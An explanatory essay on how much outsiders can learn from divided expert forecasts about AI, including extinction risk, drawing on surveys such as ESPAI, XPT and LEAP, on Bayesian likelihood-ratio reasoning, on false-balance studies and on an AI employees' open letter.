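# How much expert opinion tells us about contested AI forecasts

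## What do experts say about the future of AI, and how far apart are they?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, economists, policy specialists and experienced forecasters make predictions about when AI will match people at most kinds of work, and what will happen to people when it does. Since 2016, several organisations have collected these forecasts in surveys and tournaments. The forecasts differ widely, most of all on whether advanced AI could lead to human extinction.

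Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio are two of the most-cited scientists in the world. Bengio warns that AI could destroy humanity, but according to *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*, an October 2025 opinion essay in The New York Times, LeCun finds such talk ridiculous. In September 2026 a senior researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is close to a forecast of certain extinction if somebody builds AI far more capable than people. A list on the book's website, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, names eminent scientists who also think a catastrophe is quite possible, but campaigners picked the names, so the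 list doesn't show how common the opinion is.

A contested forecast is a prediction that informed people still disagree about widely and that events have not yet settled. An expert is someone with recognised knowledge of a relevant field, whether or not they are skilled at forecasting. Most outsiders lack the time or training to judge the technical arguments, so they would normally defer to experts. But experts disagree about the future of AI, so outsiders cannot simply adopt the expert view, and ignoring all the experts would waste whatever they do know. The question is how much outsiders can learn from such divided opinions.

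### Reading a probability forecast

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. A single forecast is hard to call right or wrong, since 30% is compatible with both rain and sunshine, but a long run of forecasts can be checked. Forecasters are calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, events they give a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time, and so on. Calibrated forecasts can still be of little use. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help residents tell which days are more likely to be wet.

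Human extinction has no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, so a probability for it expresses how strongly a person believes it will happen. Listeners may interpret the same number very differently. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% risk of doom can be shorthand inside an AI laboratory for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas most people would never board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. If a researcher says 10% and means only "I cannot rule it out", anyone who uses the figure to weigh a policy will be relying on an estimate the researcher never meant to give.

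Odds carry the same information as a probability in another form: the chance that something happens, divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, and 50% to odds of 1 to 1. Odds make it easy to work out how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. The belief held before the evidence arrives is the prior. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, connects them:

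new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose it rains on one day in ten, so the prior odds of rain are 1 to 9, and dark clouds appear at dawn on 60% of rainy days and 20% of dry days. The likelihood ratio of dark clouds is then 60/20, or 3, so a resident who sees them should raise the odds of rain to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. If the clouds appeared equally often before rainy and dry days, the ratio would be 1 and they would be no evidence either way. Likewise, how far an expert's forecast should shift an outsider's estimate depends on how much more likely the expert was to make that forecast if it is true than if it is false.

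Reports of expert opinion often confuse the spread of forecasts between experts with the uncertainty that each expert reports. If ten experts all say 50%, they agree completely, but each is very unsure. If five say 0% and five say 100%, each is certain, but the group is completely divided. The average is 50% in both cases, so readers cannot tell from the average alone whether the experts were unsure or disagreed with each other.

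### How the main surveys work

The longest-running source of figures is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 edition, the organisers contacted every author they could reach who had published in the previous year at six leading venues for AI research, including the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. They wrote to about 20,000 people, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) explains how the organisers turned the answers into dates. Each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within five years. Because the wording of such questions affects the replies, half the respondents were given the years and asked for probabilities, while the other half were given the probabilities and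 asked for years. The organisers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The often-quoted ESPAI years are therefore points on an average curve, and may not match any individual researcher's answer.

The survey's response rate was 15%, and the other 85% might think differently. In particular, researchers who worry about AI might be keener to fill in a long questionnaire about its future. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds to this concern in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", the organisers paid people to take part, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have left in annoyance at the questions on extinction. The most telling evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5%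 for the risk of extinction or something similar, the same as the whole group. (The median is the middle answer when all are put in order.) People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia replied less often than others, and those who did reply expected human-level AI sooner and gave higher risks, so their lower response rate would make the overall results less alarming.

These checks make it unlikely that a few alarmed volunteers produced the median. They protect the mean less well, because a small group of very high answers can raise it without changing the median. A self-selected audience can give very different answers from the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate on a slightly altered version of ESPAI's question was 50.5%, about three times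 the researchers' mean. The paper names self-selection as one likely reason, along with the altered question and more than two further years of AI progress.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 was much smaller than ESPAI and required far more work from each participant. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for several months. Superforecasters are generalists who have made accurate short-range predictions in forecasting tournaments. The experts came from research on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate, so only some of them knew AI well. Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams, where experts and superforecasters could try to persuade one another. The organisers recruited volunteers, partly through open advertisements, so XPT has no response rate to compare with ESPAI's. Because the volunteers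 were willing to spend months discussing existential risk, they were presumably more interested in it than the average scientist.

The same institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. Because the organisers return to the same people, they can tell whether answers shifted because people changed their minds or because different people responded. ESPAI's fresh samples do not allow this. Keeping the same people is difficult, however. In total, 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first round, in summer 2025, and the eighth, in April and May 2026.

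Nobody can measure objectively whether the world of 2030 resembles a written scenario of "rapid" AI progress, so LEAP's organisers asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the best match. The average expert's answer was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute's report at first gave this as a 23% probability of the scenario itself, and the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) rightly objected. A panelist who was sure that the scenario would not happen, but expected 23% of colleagues to say that it had, would give the same answer as one who thought it a real possibility. The institute accepted the point and corrected both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

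### Who counts as an expert

ESPAI's respondents are machine-learning researchers, who know the technology at first hand. But Grace and colleagues point out that they may lack both forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical forces that shape AI's course. AI's long-run effects depend on what machines will be able to do, whether their makers can control them, how quickly firms will adopt them and what governments will permit. Machine-learning researchers have an obvious claim to authority only on the first of these.

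Safety researchers know the arguments for danger better than anyone, but people who already find those arguments convincing are more likely to enter the field, so a high estimate from a safety researcher may partly reflect why that person took the job. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) includes few of them. Only 10.3% of its 2023 respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them, and AI Impacts treats that figure as a rough upper limit on the safety community's share. Economists can speak about adoption, wages and growth, though most of their evidence comes from technologies that did not threaten to replace human judgment altogether. Superforecasters are practiced at turning mixed evidence into probabilities, but their record comes from questions that resolve within a year or so, and nobody yet knows how well that skill carries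 over to forecasts for 2100.

In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, which asked foreign-policy experts how the world would look in 2035. More than 80% expected governance to be fragmented. They split almost evenly on who will be able to build the most advanced AI, with 46% expecting a few actors, 54% expecting dozens of states and other groups, and hardly anyone in between. The Council attributes this split to different beliefs about engineering. Some experts expect better AI to keep requiring more data and computing power, which would keep it expensive, while others expect breakthroughs that make it cheap. Specialists in diplomacy have no special knowledge of which is right, so their disagreement on this point probably reflects disagreement among technical experts.

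Two surveys found different levels of optimism among experts about AI's long-term impact, but the choice of experts may not explain the gap. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 33% of practitioners in AI and language technology took a favourable view, compared with 56% of the experts the Pew Research Center surveyed for a 2025 report. The general public was also less favourable in the newer work, at 10% against Pew's 17%, and the choice of experts cannot explain that difference. In both groups, the favourable share was about three-fifths of Pew's figure, so differences in wording, date or sampling that affected both groups alike could account for the whole gap.

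Survey results also depend on whether researchers are asked to name their own concerns or to give a probability for an outcome the survey names. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers one open question, "What worries you most about AI?" UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that they are not. AI Impacts puts the survey's response rate at 4%, well below ESPAI's, but even apart from that, the two results need not conflict. A researcher can think extinction 5% likely and still worry more about misinformation or job losses, perhaps because those harms are already visible.

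### How large the differences are

In the 2023 edition of ESPAI, now three years old, 1,321 machine-learning researchers estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Since the lower half of respondents gave 5% or less, the upper half must have averaged at least 27% for the mean to be that high. It is therefore fair to say either that the typical researcher answered 5% or that half of them averaged more than 25%. Across several versions of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

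XPT included a narrower question, the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The gap is easier to see as odds, about 1 to 32 for the experts and about 1 to 262 for the superforecasters. A superforecaster would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8 to arrive at the experts' estimate. That is stronger evidence than the dark clouds in the earlier example, and months of argument in mixed teams did not provide it.

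Experts give much higher probabilities when the threshold for disaster is lower. In late 2025, 272 international specialists took part in a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds that lets participants reconsider after seeing how the group answered. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if business continued as usual. The examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in financial losses. A bad enough cyberattack could meet the financial threshold without killing anyone, so a respondent could accept most of these figures and still agree with the superforecasters about extinction.

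The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the most recent large set of forecasts on dates, from LEAP's spring 2026 round. Participants forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the organisers defined as commercially available AI that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

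The experts' even chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. They put the chance of that at 80%, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%, and it reaches 50% only in the later 2050s. This calculation is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions. ESPAI's 2023 respondents gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task, including physical work, by 2047, assuming science continues without major disruption. In the 2022 survey, the date was 2060. When the organisers of the 2023 survey asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, the date was 2116. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, on the 2024 edition, has the subtitle "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so expected dates seem to have kept moving closer.

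The range from 2039 to 2065 describes how unsure the typical LEAP expert is. Experts also disagree with one another, and an earlier LEAP question, now out of date because of later events, shows how widely. In 2025 the organisers asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and a quarter gave 30% or less.

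Experts and superforecasters are closer together in LEAP than they were in XPT. Both groups rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. The two groups could still disagree about extinction, because the scale measures how large people expect AI's effects to be, not whether they expect them to be fatal.

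Opinions about what to do are even further removed from forecasts. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Researchers in the 2023 edition of ESPAI had disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better. The newer result does not give a probability for any outcome. A researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% may think that enough to justify a halt, while another who puts it at 20% may oppose one for fear that a less careful country would take the lead.

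AI researchers may not realise how divided they are. The 2023 ESPAI asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform people at every task. Only 10% answered "a lot", and 44% answered "not much".

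## What does it prove that some experts hold a view?

News stories, campaign websites and open letters often support a contested forecast by citing experts who believe it. Even when the experts are real and the quotations accurate, readers can learn very little about the future from them. In a large field, a few able people will believe almost any forecast with a decent argument behind it, so the chance of finding a believer is often about the same whether the forecast is right or wrong.

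### How likely is it that at least one expert agrees?

Suppose N experts have each made up their minds about a claim. If the claim is true, each has a probability q1 of believing it. If it is false, each has a smaller probability q0 of believing it, since experts can misread evidence or fall for a bad argument.

A given expert fails to believe a true claim with probability 1 − q1. If the experts judge independently of one another, the probability that none of them believes it is (1 − q1)^N. In every other case at least one does, so the probability of finding a believer is 1 − (1 − q1)^N. The same steps with q0 give the probability of finding a believer when the claim is false. Dividing the two gives the likelihood ratio of the observation "at least one expert believes this":

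likelihood ratio = [1 − (1 − q1)^N] / [1 − (1 − q0)^N]

If q1 is 10% and q0 is 2%, each expert is five times as likely to believe the claim if it is true. The value of finding one believer nevertheless shrinks quickly as the field grows:

| Number of experts | Chance of at least one believer if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 10% | 4.3 |
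| 10 | 65% | 18% | 3.6 |
| 50 | 99% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 87% | 1.15 |
| 500 | almost 100% | almost 100% | practically 1 |

Someone who gives the claim a 10% chance should raise this to about 32% on learning that at least one of five experts believes it, but only to about 11% on learning that at least one of a hundred does. With 500 experts, finding a believer is almost no evidence for the claim. Even if the claim is false, about ten of them will believe it on average, so there is practically certain to be at least one.

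AI research is much larger than that. If each of the roughly 20,000 authors whom ESPAI's organisers contacted in 2023 had a one-in-a-thousand chance of believing a certain false forecast, we would expect about 20 believers, and the chance of finding none would be roughly two in a billion. A campaigner could probably list a dozen qualified supporters on a web page without misquoting anybody. The formula understates the chance of finding none a little, because researchers influence one another and so tend to believe or disbelieve together, but a field this large can still easily contain some dissenters.

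In *Expert Disagreement* (2017), the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman similarly argues that a question is controversial only if experts can be found on every side of it. Anyone who knows that a forecast is contested therefore already knows that some experts support it, and learns nothing when somebody cites one.

### Why the share of believers can tell us more

Counting how many experts believe a claim can be informative even when the existence of believers is not. If k experts out of N believe it, the likelihood ratio is:

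(q1/q0)^k × [(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^(N − k)

"Some experts believe it" is true whether two, five or ten out of a hundred experts believe a claim, but the evidence differs greatly between these cases. With the same figures as before, each believer multiplies the odds by 5 and each non-believer multiplies them by about 0.92. Ten believers give a combined ratio of about 4,600, which is overwhelming support for the claim. Five give a ratio very close to 1, which leaves the odds nearly unchanged, and two give a ratio of about 1/170, which is strong evidence against the claim.

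A ratio of 4,600 is unlikely in practice, partly because experts do not judge independently. A more serious problem is that readers seldom know q1 or q0, and the calculation requires both. If 10% of experts would believe the claim when it is true and 8% when it is false, ten believers in a hundred give a ratio of only 1.3. If the true figures are 30% and 10%, the same ten believers count against the claim by more than 100,000 to 1, because we would expect about thirty believers if the claim were true.

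In some fields, a researcher could estimate q0 by counting how many experts had believed the wrong answer to questions that are now settled, but no questions about human extinction have been settled. A reader who learns that a certain share of AI researchers are worried has to guess how many would be worried if AI were in fact safe, and people's guesses will differ. Someone who thinks any powerful new technology would alarm a tenth of its makers, whether or not it was dangerous, has no reason to change their estimate of the danger when they learn that a tenth of AI researchers are alarmed.

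### Who chose the expert?

If a reader meets one expert at random and that expert believes the claim, the likelihood ratio is q1/q0, or 5 in the example. If an advocate searched through 500 experts to find a believer, the ratio is practically 1. The two experts may use the same words, so the reader needs to know how the quoted expert was chosen.

Even a mild suspicion that a journalist chose an expert for their view makes the quotation much weaker evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that the journalist picked the expert at random and a 10% chance that the journalist went looking for a believer and was certain to find one. The probability of reading such a quotation is then 19% if the claim is true and 11.8% if it is false, a ratio of 1.6 instead of the 5 that a random pick would give. If the reader thinks the two explanations are equally likely, the ratio falls to 1.08,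 and the quotation is mostly evidence of what the journalist wanted to show.

Someone looking for an expert to quote on AI risk can find almost any estimate. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20% and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton 10% to 20%, while Yann LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of the people quoted use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. An editor could accurately quote Yampolskiy in an alarming article or LeCun in a soothing one.

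Many journalists try to be fair by quoting one expert from each side. Critics call this false balance when nearly all the experts agree. One remedy is to report how many experts hold each view, but Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, found that even exact numbers do not fully solve the problem.

Derek Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, began with film reviews. Paid online participants estimated the overall scores that a review website had given to ten unnamed films. Critics had agreed that five of the films were good and had disagreed about the rest. A control group saw a table showing how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each film had received. Another group saw the same table and excerpts from each film's most positive and most negative reviews. The instructions explained how the excerpts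 had been chosen, so this group could have ignored them and relied on the table.

They did not quite manage it. In all three versions of the experiment, people who had read the conflicting excerpts distinguished less sharply between the good films and the divisive ones. The effect was fairly small in two versions, at about a third of a standard deviation. It was larger, at 0.59 standard deviations, in the version where participants had to read each excerpt in order to rate it. There, the excerpts lowered the average estimate for the good films from 88.9 to 84.0 and hardly changed the estimate for the divisive ones.

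Koehler then used real answers from a panel of leading American economists. The panel was nearly unanimous on two of the four questions. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, and 2% disagreed. The panel was split on the other two. For example, 38% agreed and 36% disagreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. Each of the 393 participants in the analysis saw the percentages for one question, and some also saw a comment from an economist on each side. On the nearly unanimous questions, the comments made participants see less agreement among the economists and less inclined to think the panel agreed enough to guide policy. The comments changed little on the divided questions.

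These experiments measured what people thought the experts believed, and Koehler deliberately avoided topics the participants felt strongly about. Northwestern University (2022) describes three later experiments that found false balance can also make people doubt the scientific consensus on climate change.

AI experts do disagree, so a journalist who quotes one from each side is reporting a real dispute, but the two quotations can still mislead readers about what most experts think. An article that set Yampolskiy against LeCun would leave out the median ESPAI respondent, who put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5%. Koehler did not test cases like this, but his results suggest that printing the median beside the two quotations would only partly correct the false impression.

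### What does Geoffrey Irving's 50% add?

Geoffrey Irving worked on AI at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a post he has since left. In his October TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% and calls for a pause in AI development.

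The more worried half of ESPAI's respondents had averaged at least 27% three years earlier, so a good many researchers must already have held views like Irving's. A reader who knew this should assign a likelihood ratio of about 1 to the mere fact that one of them had written an essay.

If a reader had decided in advance to ask Irving, the UK institute's former chief scientist, for a forecast, the answer could have carried real weight, even as a sample of one, because nobody would have selected it for its content. But readers of the TIME essay did not choose Irving in advance. Dozens of people have comparable posts or prizes, and those who put the risk to humanity at about 50% have the strongest reason to write about it in a magazine. An equally senior scientist who puts the risk at 2% may never write such an essay.

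Irving says he is "not claiming precision" and uses the 50% figure to emphasise that some of the most basic debates about AI remain open. Open debates alone are little evidence of danger, since they could be just as open in a world where AI will turn out to be safe. Irving must also find the arguments for disaster fairly strong, because plenty of researchers see the same uncertainty and give a much lower number. He sets out some of those arguments, on what AI systems will be able to do, what they will be motivated to do and how people will respond. A reader who can follow them will learn more from checking them than from knowing that Irving accepts them.

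### What did the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" agree to?

An open letter has many signatories, so it can seem to show how common a view is among experts, and not only that some of them hold it. In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published one, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version of the page listed 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. A week after publication the total had risen to more than 1,300, according to *STATEMENT* (2026), a press release from the office of Josh Gottheimer, a US congressman who supported the letter.

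We can't work out what share of a group signed a letter without knowing how many people could have signed. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reproduces a rough calculation by the AI researcher Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures from three companies by their headcounts on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's, and 1.9% of the staff at Google and its AI lab DeepMind, or about 4% across all three.

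Both the signatures and the headcounts behind these percentages include people in non-research jobs, so the percentages are not shares of expert opinion. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the list in *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Most of the best-known signatories are researchers, but recruiters, salespeople and a content producer also signed, and their jobs give them no special insight into where AI is heading. Counting only researchers in both figures might well give a higher share, and thezvi notes that far more than 4% of the most prominent people signed.

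We also can't assume that the other 96% disagreed. Some will not have seen the letter, and some never sign anything. About 4% of the staff would have signed if half agreed with the letter and one in twelve of those signed it, or if only 4% agreed and all of them signed. The share who agreed could therefore be anywhere from about 4% to nearly everyone.

A second problem is that the statement's wording is weaker than some news outlets reported. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They also agreed that there is "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it. They did not give a probability, mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down yet. But ABC7 San Francisco's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a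 slowdown* (2026), a report from CNN, said in its first sentence that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, wrote more accurately that they wanted the means to slow AI down "if it ever becomes necessary".

People with very different forecasts could sign the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in "a deadly race" and must coordinate to survive. Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, signed but opposed any halt and imagined "a thousand beautiful futures". thezvi approves of the ambiguity because it let people support the request without taking a particular view of the risks. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks the letter plays down the danger to get more signatures. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% both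 have good reason to want an emergency brake, so their signatures do little to help an outsider distinguish between the two forecasts.

The letter is much better evidence for its narrower claim that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Several signatories run those companies or lead their research, so they know firsthand what the companies believe, but this doesn't show that the companies are right. thezvi also takes the letter as unmistakable proof that many employees are terrified. Some of the signatories' comments do sound frightened, but people could sign a request for better tools without being terrified.

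### When does the existence of supporters count for more?

Finding an expert who supports a claim can show that it deserves attention, even if it does little to show that it is true. Suppose that, in a field of 100 experts, each has a 2% chance of believing a serious idea that is wrong, and a 0.01% chance of believing a crank idea such as a flat Earth. The field is then about 87 times more likely to contain at least one believer in the serious idea than in the crank one. In a field of 20,000, however, even the crank idea would have two believers on average, and the ratio would fall to about 1.2. One or two names are therefore not enough to show that an idea about AI is serious. Surveys can show this, as ESPAI did when more than a third of its respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

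In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he had worried about climate change instead, while knowing that many very intelligent people disagreed and that he had thought much less about AI. Their disagreement led him to read their arguments rather than adopt their estimate. He tells readers that he is far too uncertain to persuade them of any particular position.

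A statement against the speaker's own interest can also be stronger evidence than one that serves it. Car dealers praise their cars whether or not the cars are good, so their praise has a likelihood ratio near 1. If one dealer in ten would warn customers about a dangerous car, and only one in a hundred would warn them about a safe one, a warning has a ratio of 10. When people who build AI for a living say it could kill everyone, they seem to be in the position of the dealer who warns customers.

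People disagree about whether AI company employees who warn of extinction are speaking against their employers' interest. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the risk of extinction in the next ten years above 10%. According to Axios, many people saw the statement, made weeks before a share sale that could value the company at 2 trillion dollars, as either a terrible blunder or calculated marketing. If it was a blunder, Hubinger was speaking against his employer's interest. But if frightening talk makes a company's product look powerful, employees might say such things about a safe technology too, which would make their warnings weaker evidence of danger. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball describes the extinction story as one that the AI industry itself has imposed.

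Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Their employees therefore risked little by signing it, and the signatures don't look much like brave confessions. A mechanism that slowed every company equally might even suit a company that wants to be careful and fears being overtaken. But a government that can slow AI down can also cost these companies a great deal of money, so the signatures still deserve some extra weight.

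An expert's view is harder to dismiss as marketing when the expert gives something up because of it. Gowers reports that Jacob Tsimerman announced, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, that he would leave mathematical research to work on AI safety. One reason was his fear that AI could kill everyone. The other was that he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed, which makes the sacrifice smaller. Such a step is good evidence that an expert is sincere, but it doesn't make an honest mistake any less likely.

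We should similarly discount evidence from people who change their minds. If a particular sceptic is five times more likely to convert when a claim is true than when it is false, that conversion has a likelihood ratio of 5. But a field with hundreds of sceptics will produce some converts whether the claim is true or not, so the formula for "at least one believer" applies to converts too. We should also count the people who moved in the opposite direction. Sandman advises communicators who want to convince sceptics to find an expert who leans the other way, so a surprising spokesperson may simply have been picked by a skilled communicator.

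Finding no supporters of a view would tell us much more than finding some. In the earlier example, with q1 at 10% and q0 at 2%, finding no believer among 10 experts has a likelihood ratio of about 0.43. Among 100 experts it is about 1/5,000. As the field grows, finding at least one believer becomes weaker evidence for the view, and finding none becomes stronger evidence against it. This holds only if somebody has looked properly and supporters feel free to speak, since supporters of an unpopular view may keep quiet. The main contested forecasts about AI, both alarming and reassuring, all have well-known defenders, so none of them can be discounted on this basis.

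### Can expert opinion itself be an argument for AI risk?

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* ends with an argument from expert opinion, after nine about how AI could cause a disaster. Its premise is that AI researchers, forecasting specialists, experts on AI risk and some social scientists are among the people best placed to judge the danger. The median members of these groups often put the probability of human extinction or a similar loss of power at roughly 0.4% to 5%. According to the argument, these probabilities are substantial and are therefore a reason to think the risk is real.

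This argument is much better than a list of worried celebrities, because an advocate can't hand-pick a median as easily as a quotation. But it still lacks a q0, because nobody knows what the median would be if AI posed no danger. A figure like 5% may mean only "I cannot rule it out". The top of the range is also more than ten times the bottom. The figures do support the modest conclusion that informed people do not regard the risk as negligible. Even small probabilities matter when the whole population is at stake, and Gowers points out that reducing the risk by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. A lot therefore depends on the estimates, but that doesn't make them more reliable.

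AI Impacts itself gives the counterargument that most of these groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting. It knows of none that has shown skill at predicting speculative events more than five years ahead.

Readers who discussed the list online were harsher, and one was surprised to see expert opinion rated the least compelling of the ten. A critic replied that AI experts had mostly dismissed the possibility of human-level AI in the past, and that five years earlier someone could have assembled a near-consensus of experts against worrying. On this view, today's expert opinions deserve little more trust than the earlier ones unless experts have become better judges. The objection is serious, but experts may have changed their minds because AI systems have changed enormously, as experts who respond to evidence should.

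A defender of the argument answered that the experts could have concluded that AI was safe, but did not. The defender thought this was especially strong evidence when the experts came from outside the circle that first raised the alarm. That is reasonable, because outsiders have fewer social reasons to believe in the danger if it is not real, so their q0 is lower.

Other readers objected that the experts had been persuaded by arguments about AI rather than by other experts' opinions, and that anyone able to assess those arguments should do so directly. This is right about readers who have already worked through the other nine arguments. If they add the experts' probabilities as a tenth, they are likely to count much of the same reasoning twice. They can still learn something from the experts, who may have noticed a flaw or a strength that they missed, but less than the percentages alone suggest.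 People who cannot assess the arguments can use the experts' opinions as a substitute without counting anything twice.

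## How much of the scatter in expert forecasts is chance?

A researcher who predicts that AI will match people by 2040 might have said 2055 if asked a week later. The answer might also have been different if the survey had used different wording, or if the researcher had read a sceptic's arguments before an enthusiast's. A view is stochastic to the extent that the same person could easily have given another answer for reasons like these.

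The more an expert's answer depends on chance, the less an outsider can learn from it. Suppose an expert has an 80% chance of believing a claim if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false, so that the expert's belief has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the expert instead decides by coin toss half the time, the probabilities become 65% and 35%, and the ratio falls to about 1.9. If the expert always decides by coin toss, the ratio is 1 and the belief provides no evidence.

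Asking experts the same question twice can reveal the influence of a passing mood, but not of chance events that affect their forecasts for decades. In the 2023 edition of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years sooner than the others did. If the reason is that different arguments were popular at their universities, then where they happened to study changed their forecasts, and they would probably give much the same answers if asked again a week later.

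### Answers from people who have no opinion

In the 1950s, interviewers asked the same sample of Americans the same political questions three times over four years. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed coins. Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion on these issues and made up an answer because an interviewer asked for one. He called such answers "non-attitudes".

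The third interview gave evidence against the possibility that people had changed their minds for good reasons. People's first answers predicted their third answers just as well as their second answers did. If opinions had drifted gradually, the second answers would have been the better predictor, because less time had passed. Converse showed that this pattern would arise if one group had firm opinions and never changed sides, while everyone else answered at random each time. This model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. It fitted the other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small third group who had truly changed their minds.

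The model gives a rough estimate of how many people were guessing. If a share s of the public has firm opinions and the rest toss coins, the share who take the same side twice is s + (1 − s)/2. For this to equal 65%, s must be 30%, so the other 70% answer at random. A quarter of the random answerers would give the same answer in all three interviews by luck and look like people with firm opinions.

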